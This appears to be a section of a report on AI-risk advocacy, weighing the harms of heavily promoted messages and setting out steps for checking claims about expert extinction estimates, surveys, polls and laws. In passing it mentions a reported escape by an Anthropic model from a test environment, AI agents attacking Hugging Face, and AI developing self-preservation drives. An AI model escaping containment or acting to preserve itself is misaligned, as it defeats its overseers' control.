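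The evidence of a backlash is clearer in one case. Leading the Future put $8 million towards defeating Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees then protested so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

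Paid work with online creators raises the same suspicion on a smaller scale. ControlAI reaches far more people this way than through its own YouTube channel, where all the videos in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the practice. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science channel, received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of their content during that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

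Opponents have used such payments to attack AI risk messages. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen, who himself helps to fund Leading the Future, dismisses efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer.

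A sponsor can answer part of this by disclosing the payment and leaving the creator free to disagree. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts make it harder to call him a mouthpiece, but ControlAI paid for his audience and not his endorsement, so a viewer who asks him what he believes may come away less worried. Nobody appears to have tested how learning who paid for a video about AI changes viewers' trust. A campaigner could test this cheaply by showing the same video to two random groups and telling only one of them about the sponsor.

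### Despair and violence

A person who believes that everyone will soon die, and that nothing lawful can prevent it, may give up or, in rare cases, decide that violence is justified. Research on fear supports the claim about giving up better than the claim about violence. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined earlier studies of frightening messages, mainly about health. Strong fear changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective. When they did not, they tended to react defensively, for example by denying the danger. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, similarly told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference".

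Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer also reports that he had written online about existential risk and had posted 34 messages over about two years on a public discussion server run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. These are allegations rather than court findings.

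PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that does not show why he acted, and many people have encountered the same ideas without attacking anyone. Police also arrested two other people within 48 hours for allegedly shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. Those two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

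Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. It cites the climate movement, which spent decades telling the public that the stakes were existential without a matching rise in danger to oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because climate change threatens people gradually, whereas some campaigners warn of an AI catastrophe within a few years. Someone who thinks time has almost run out has less reason to wait for a law.

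People who work on AI quickly condemned the attack. Many of the approving comments on Instagram and Reddit came from outside the field, and the people celebrating were not those who fear extinction. The journalist Brian Merchant linked such reactions to a story about unaccountable billionaires. If he is right, campaigners should worry about messages that name a culprit as well as those that predict death. Naming a culprit seems to make a message more persuasive, but it also gives angry people a target.

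Campaigners can at least control their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, over podcast clips in which he had called burning down the AI companies' laboratories the "proper reaction" to their race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down, but listeners could have taken him literally.

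### Ranking the six dangers

The ranking below concerns only how good the evidence is that heavy promotion of an AI message does the harm in question.

| Rank | Danger | Best evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors seem true | Repeated experiments over almost fifty years | Tests with claims about AI |
| 2 | One party takes over | Party gaps in polls, and Democratic campaigns against data centres | Proof that promotion caused the gaps |
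| 3 | Suspected motives | Polls and focus groups that show distrust of AI companies | Tests of paid messages |
| 4 | False alarms | Tornado deaths and a laboratory study | Any sign of lost trust in warnings about AI |
| 5 | Despair or violence | Research on fear for despair, and one alleged attacker's writings for violence | Evidence of a cause |
| 6 | Crowding out | Complaints from people who work on present harms | Data on budgets and laws |

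Crowding out ranks last because someone has tested for it directly, at least in individuals, and did not find it. Third and fourth place are a close call, since the tornado study measured deaths while the polls on AI money only recorded what people said they would do.

Violence would rank higher if these dangers were ordered by severity, because a single attack could kill someone and discredit peaceful campaigners for years. That gives campaigners good reason to watch their language, even without proof that it affects the risk of violence. The danger with the best evidence is also the one they can do most about, because they can check whether a message is true before paying to promote it to millions of people.

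## How to check that a message is accurate and stays so

A campaign that chooses its messages by test score selects for appeal rather than accuracy. If accurate and inaccurate messages appeal equally, the top-scoring message is as likely to be inaccurate as any other, and if exaggeration adds to appeal, it is more likely to be.

Suppose a campaign tests 18 messages, of which 12 are accurate and 6 exaggerate, and each exaggerated message is twice as likely to win as each accurate one. An exaggerated message then wins half the time, although only a third of the messages exaggerate. A larger sample would not help, because it only identifies the most appealing message more reliably.

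Testing messages for appeal can favor inaccurate ones even if nobody lies. Phrases such as "at least", "in some places" and "with present methods" make a sentence longer and less striking, so drafts without them will probably score better. The simplest remedy is to check every message before the test, so that only accurate ones compete. Someone other than the writer should do the checking. A campaign that checks only after the test has to give up any inaccurate message that scored well, and once the advertising has started, repetition makes any error feel true.

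### 1. Split the message into fact, forecast, value and demand

A fact is a claim about the past or present that evidence can settle. A forecast is a claim about the future, and a checker can only check whether the speaker has presented it fairly. A value is a judgement about what is good or bad, and a demand is a request that somebody do something.

The book title "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" contains only a forecast. People who hear it add the value judgment themselves (everyone's death would be terrible) and usually the demand (nobody should build it). The title omits the condition that companies build superhuman AI "with present methods", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* puts it. If someone found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the title would be wrong, but the book's forecast could still be right.

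Experts differ widely about this forecast, and their numbers are hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of the risk of human extinction that researchers made public that autumn. The table also includes one from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which International Business Times reported.

| Researcher | Estimate | By when | Condition |
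|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Within ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No date | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reportedly) | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Within ten years | None stated |

An average of these four numbers would be meaningless because the researchers answered different questions. Williams's figure, which looks the most alarming, applies only if nobody slows AI down. If he thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger completely, his overall estimate would be 35%. Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

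These four people spoke up because they were worried, so the table leaves out people who are not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field also surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

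The respondents did not divide neatly into the two clusters. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. A campaigner who cited only the 77% would hide the disagreement about whether the risks are overstated.

The least concerned respondents knew the least about ideas from AI safety research, but this is weak evidence that the sceptics are uninformed. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study those ideas, and the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

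A fair presentation of a disputed forecast states who is making it, what would happen, by when and on what condition, and that others disagree. Small slips can change the meaning. According to the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Anthropic researchers saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". In the article itself, Hubinger's estimate is for the next decade. A reader who takes "this decade" to end in 2030 will think the danger is about six years closer than he suggested.

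Someone who believes the book's title could say, "I think that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die. Other researchers disagree." A person who doesn't believe it could say, "Some people who build AI think there's at least a one-in-ten chance that it will kill us all. Others think there's almost none, and nobody knows how to calculate the odds." Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, has an even shorter version. It says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the second-best answer is probably not, though the odds are worryingly high. But "probably not" is still a forecast, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject it.

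By contrast, the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which advocates can use in meetings with American lawmakers, suggests a false reply to "experts disagree". The reply is that experts disagree about how large the risk is and how soon it will come, but not about whether it exists, and that "even the floor is 10%". LeCun's estimate is far below 10%, as are those of many of the researchers in the largest surveys.

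### 2. Trace each fact to its first source

"Half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of extinction" is a claim about how researchers answered a survey, though it sounds like a forecast. It comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The 2022 results are in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and the 2023 results are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, and Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures.

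| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median estimate | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | No more than half |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered the most general question on extinction | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% on the general question | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
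| December 2024 | 1,580, of whom 1,489 answered one of three versions | Human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment | 10% on the general question | 51% across the three versions |

If the median estimate in 2022 was 5%, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so no more than half can have given 10% or more.

In 2023, "half" was true only for the question that produced the highest share. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that researchers were randomly given one of three very similar questions about extinction, including one that asked about the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Only the latest survey supports "about half" without picking a favourable question. It had 1,489 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

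The slogan still needs three corrections. Half of the researchers gave *at least* 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. The question also covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who put disempowerment at 9% and extinction at 1% would have answered 10%. The researchers answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before the results came out and well before the incidents of summer 2026.

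The term "AI researchers" also needs care. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. The 1,489 answers about extinction came from about 7.5% of the addresses. Grace and her colleagues think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

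A low response rate would seriously bias the results if worried researchers were much more likely to reply. AI Impacts has a good answer to this concern, at least for 2023. The invitation did not mention risk, and researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group, so worried researchers alone did not produce that result. The newer figure of 51% would need the same check.

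An accurate version is longer but still usable: "In a survey from late 2024, about half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power." Opponents will probably cite a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which, Portfolio reports, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Both results can be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something she thinks is certain to happen. In the AI Impacts survey that the message cites, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

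Claims tend to change as people pass them on, so a checker should go back to the original source, even when a respectable one repeats the claim. In describing the AI Impacts work, Field writes that roughly 40% of respondents saw a *more than* 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but AI Impacts had counted people who said *at least* 10%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a lot of respondents may have said exactly 10%, and Field's wording would leave them out.

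A claim can even change within one document. On the first page of *AI Safety Briefing*, a four-page handout for American lawmakers, Torres (2026) attributes an estimate of a 10–25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe" to the head of Anthropic. On the last page, Torres attributes the same estimate to "the CEOs building these systems". Torres also reports that more than 136,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence by April 2026, but the Future of Life Institute listed 71,390 signatures in July. The two totals may count different things, and a campaigner should find out whether they do before using either.

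Original sources can contain mistakes too. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers "at the time", but also lists AI Impacts' larger 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Somebody probably reused the earlier survey's description.

Several sources that agree may also have only one origin. Portfolio and SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* both give a median of 10% for the latest survey. Both draw on the same results, so the second article adds very little confidence. Confirmation from a chatbot is even more misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The paper cautions that these answers are not independent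 judgements, because the models probably learned them partly from published surveys of experts. A campaigner who asks a chatbot whether 10% is about right may just be getting the survey result back.

Finally, "AI researchers say" can refer to very few people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of AI researchers want to slow the development of the most advanced systems. That figure comes from a survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to nearly 50%.

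### 3. Check scales and comparisons

Two claims about public opinion attributed to the Seismic Foundation seem to contradict each other. In the essay that described the British trial of messages, a technology entrepreneur writes that Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that this concern has held at around 60%.

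A checker would need the exact questions to settle the matter, and neither text gives them alongside the figures. Trippenbach and colleagues cite 2023 research by a British government department and Seismic's own 2025 survey. That survey, the basis of Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), took place only in June 2025, so it could not have measured a two-year fall by itself. The 67% must come from an earlier survey, which may have used different wording, answer options or countries.

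The answer options alone could explain a fall of that size. In the summer of 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 Americans how concerned they were about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports these answers:

| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely concerned | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Very concerned | 26.8% | 57.9% |
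| Somewhat concerned | 27.4% | 85.3% |
| Not at all concerned | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| Unfamiliar with the topic | 5.2% | 100% |

Verasight's headline figure is 85%, but 58% or 31% would have been just as accurate with the right label. If a pollster counted the "somewhat concerned" one year and left them out the next, concern would seem to drop by 27 points without anyone changing their mind. That is almost as large as the 31-point fall in the entrepreneur's essay.

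The subject of the question also matters. "Loss of human oversight" might make one person think of a hospital that lets software choose treatments, and another of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Readers can also attach a number to the wrong question. The entrepreneur cites another 60% figure from Seismic, for people who worry that AI will replace human relationships, and a reader who remembers only "Seismic" and "60%" could easily confuse it with the figure for loss of control.

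A campaigner should therefore not claim that concern has fallen or held steady. She could ask Seismic for both questionnaires and compare the wording, the answers counted as concern, the countries and the dates. If these don't match, she can still cite the newer figure along with the question people were asked, but she can't describe a trend.

Whether "most people" believe something also depends on the cut-off used. In Politico's September 2026 poll of six countries, between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. But Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, notes that on average only 12% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, while 22% to 33% in each country saw a very low risk or none. The message "Most people fear that AI will wipe us out" would overstate these results, because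 it suggests that people who see at least a moderate risk expect the outcome.

Words such as "catastrophe" can hide even larger differences in scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices don't change. Here a catastrophe means something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the finding may not be worse than the AI Impacts results, although it sounds far worse. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, and a million deaths is about one person in every 8,000 alive. The list of risks also includes environmental harm and unemployment. A campaigner could quote the finding accurately, but putting it beside a sentence about extinction would mislead readers.

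Comparisons need the same treatment. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* recommends the line "If there's a 10% chance the airplane crashes, you don't fly," which shows well that 10% is a high risk of death. But engineers can calculate crash rates from millions of past flights, whereas the 10% for AI is a judgement about something that has never happened. A flight also ends within a day, but the general AI Impacts question had no time limit. The comparison is too mild in one respect, because a passenger can decide not to fly, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that someone else builds. A campaigner who uses the line should present the 10% as an estimate, not a measured rate.

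### 4. Check the date

A true statement about the law can become false as soon as the law changes. In his April 2026 handout, Torres writes that there are "zero federal safety requirements for AI development" in the United States. Others claim more broadly that there are no federal safety requirements for AI, or that AI is unregulated.

The claim that AI is unregulated is false. The European Union adopted a law on AI in 2024, and several American states have passed their own measures (Dima, 2026, *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*). Britain's Online Safety Act also covers some AI services. A campaigner who thinks these rules are weak or badly enforced should say that instead.

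"There are no federal safety requirements for AI" is also too broad, even if it refers only to the United States. Federal regulators review medical devices, including those that use AI, before companies can sell them. Anyone who knows this will have a reason to distrust the rest of the message.

Torres's wording is narrower because he refers to the development of AI. Indirect evidence suggests that it was still accurate in late 2026. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* shows that the bill to pause advanced AI was still only a proposal in September. Casar was still calling for Congress to act after the November elections. If Congress had already required developers to test their most capable models, both the bill's supporters and its opponents would probably have mentioned it.

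That is reasonable evidence about Congress, but not all federal requirements come from Congress. An agency can issue a rule, a president can sign an order, and a department can put safety conditions in its contracts with AI companies. These measures may get little press coverage. Before printing the claim in December 2026, a campaigner would need someone, preferably a lawyer, to search the statutes, the published agency rules and the executive orders.

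She would also have to decide what counts as a safety requirement. A duty to report accidents probably counts, even though it doesn't prevent them, but a promise that companies can break without penalty does not. If the search finds nothing, she could use a more exact sentence with a date: "As of 10 December 2026, no federal law makes AI companies test their most capable models for loss of control before using them." Unlike "zero requirements," this also shows lawmakers what is missing.

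A related line in Torres's handout is that "a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer". Both have to pay taxes, follow employment law and keep their premises safe, and Torres cites no count of their duties. He is probably thinking of health inspectors' power to close a dirty kitchen. A campaigner could make that comparison directly, after checking that no inspector has a similar power over an AI laboratory.

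A relative date can also become wrong as time passes. Under the heading "Why now", the handout lists an escape from a test environment by Anthropic's newest AI as having happened "this month". Someone who downloaded the handout in December and read that line aloud would be telling listeners that an April event happened in December. The handout gives the month of its last update, but in small print, which speakers rarely read out. Writing "in April 2026" would have kept the line accurate.

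### 5. Ask hearers to restate the message

An accurately worded message can still leave people with a false belief, so the next check is what they heard. A campaigner can show the message once to about 30 people from each group she wants to reach, talk about something else for a few minutes, and then ask them what it said. She should also ask what they expect to happen, where and when, and what they think somebody should do about it. Two people who did not write the message can then sort the answers and mark every claim that goes beyond the evidence.

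Thirty people are enough to discover a common misunderstanding, but not to measure precisely how common it is. If one hearer in ten misunderstands the message in a particular way, the chance that at least one of the 30 will do so is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The campaigner should decide before the test how many wrong answers are too many, because it is tempting to excuse them once she has grown fond of the message.

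A leaflet might correctly state that a new data centre "could use up to a million litres of water a day". Many readers would probably restate this as "we're going to run out of water". Whether that is true depends on facts the leaflet leaves out.

In a town that supplies 50 million litres a day, the data centre would use at most 2% of the water. If its permit allows a million litres but it normally uses 300,000, its usual share is 0.6%. In a dry town that supplies 4 million, it could use up to a quarter, and residents would have good reason to object. The same sentence would therefore be a fair warning in the dry town but misleading in the first.

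The checker would also have to ask where the water comes from and what happens to it afterwards. Using treated waste water doesn't reduce the supply of drinking water the way using water from the town's wells does. Water that evaporates in a cooling tower is lost, but a plant may return some of the rest. Some figures also include water used at distant power stations, which does not come from the town.

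Units are another source of error. One cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so confusing the two makes a figure wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the leaflet had claimed a million cubic metres a day, the data centre in the first town would need 20 times as much water as the whole system supplies. Comparing the claim with the town's total supply would expose the mistake immediately.

If the publisher of a figure for water use corrects it, the campaign should withdraw everything that used the old figure. It should also test the new wording on people who haven't seen either version, because a corrected number may leave the same false impression. "Up to 300,000 litres a day" still sounds enormous to someone who doesn't know how much water a town uses, but "less than 1% of the town's water" does not.

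Extinction messages can have implied claims too. According to Common Dreams, Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone, but also that "the risk from present models is low". Someone who hears only the first part may conclude that the chatbot on her phone could kill her. If several hearers restate the message this way, adding "future" before "AI" might correct the misunderstanding. If they still think of current chatbots, the message needs a sentence about companies trying to build systems far more capable than today's.

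For a demand such as "humans should keep control of AI", the campaigner should also use the ambiguity test described at the beginning, because people can restate the demand correctly and still disagree about what it requires.

### 6. Keep, qualify or retire it

After these checks, the campaign can keep a message if its facts hold up, its forecasts are attributed to whoever made them, and most people who hear it draw conclusions that the evidence supports. It should qualify a message that is basically right but needs a condition, a date or a place. It should retire a message that is false, that nobody can trace to a source, or that needs so many qualifications that it no longer fits into a sentence or two.

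The decision should come with a date and the name of somebody responsible for the next check. The date belongs on the leaflet or in the video description as well, because supporters will go on sharing old copies. Some events should prompt a new check straight away:

- the first source publishes new results, a correction or a retraction
- a legislature, court or government agency changes a law that the message mentions
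- a person whose estimate the message uses changes it
- an AI incident changes what hearers think the words mean
- a party or company starts using the message for a demand that the campaign does not share.

Without such an event, six months is a sensible limit in a field that changes this quickly, although the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Rechecking a message can make it stronger, as the claim about half of AI researchers shows. After the 2022 survey, a careful campaigner could have said that the typical researcher saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In January 2024 she could have changed this to "between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction". Since September 2026 she could have said "about half", as long as she included disempowerment and the date of the survey. Someone who had used the slogan since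 2022 would only by luck now be closer to the evidence.

The next AI Impacts survey could change the figure again. Researchers who saw AI agents attack Hugging Face may give higher estimates, while others may give lower ones if new safeguards work. A campaigner who has said the figure comes from late 2024 can replace it without embarrassment.

Mistakes will get through even with good checks. When a campaign finds one in a message it has promoted, it should publish a correction in the same places and, if possible, with a similar budget. A correction on a website that few people visit will not reach the people who saw the advertisement. This is expensive, and some campaigners will worry that it gives their opponents something to quote, but opponents who find the mistake first will quote it anyway and can add that the campaign kept quiet about it.

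The table gives a verdict on each of the five messages as of December 2026.

| Message | Verdict | What to say instead | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." | Qualify | "I think that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die. Other researchers disagree." | Someone demonstrates a convincing way to control far more capable AI |
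| "Half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of extinction." | Qualify | "In late 2024, about half of the AI researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power." | AI Impacts publishes its next survey |
| "Concern about losing control of AI has fallen from 67% to 36%." | Retire | Nothing about a trend until both questions are known to match | Seismic supplies the questionnaires |
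| "There are no federal safety requirements for AI." | Retire | If a legal search confirms it: "As of this date, no federal law makes AI companies test their most capable models for loss of control before using them." | Congress, the president or a federal agency acts on AI |
| "Data centres are draining our water." | Qualify | "This data centre could use a quarter of our town's water in a dry summer," where local figures support it | The developer changes its permit or cooling system, or the town's supply changes |
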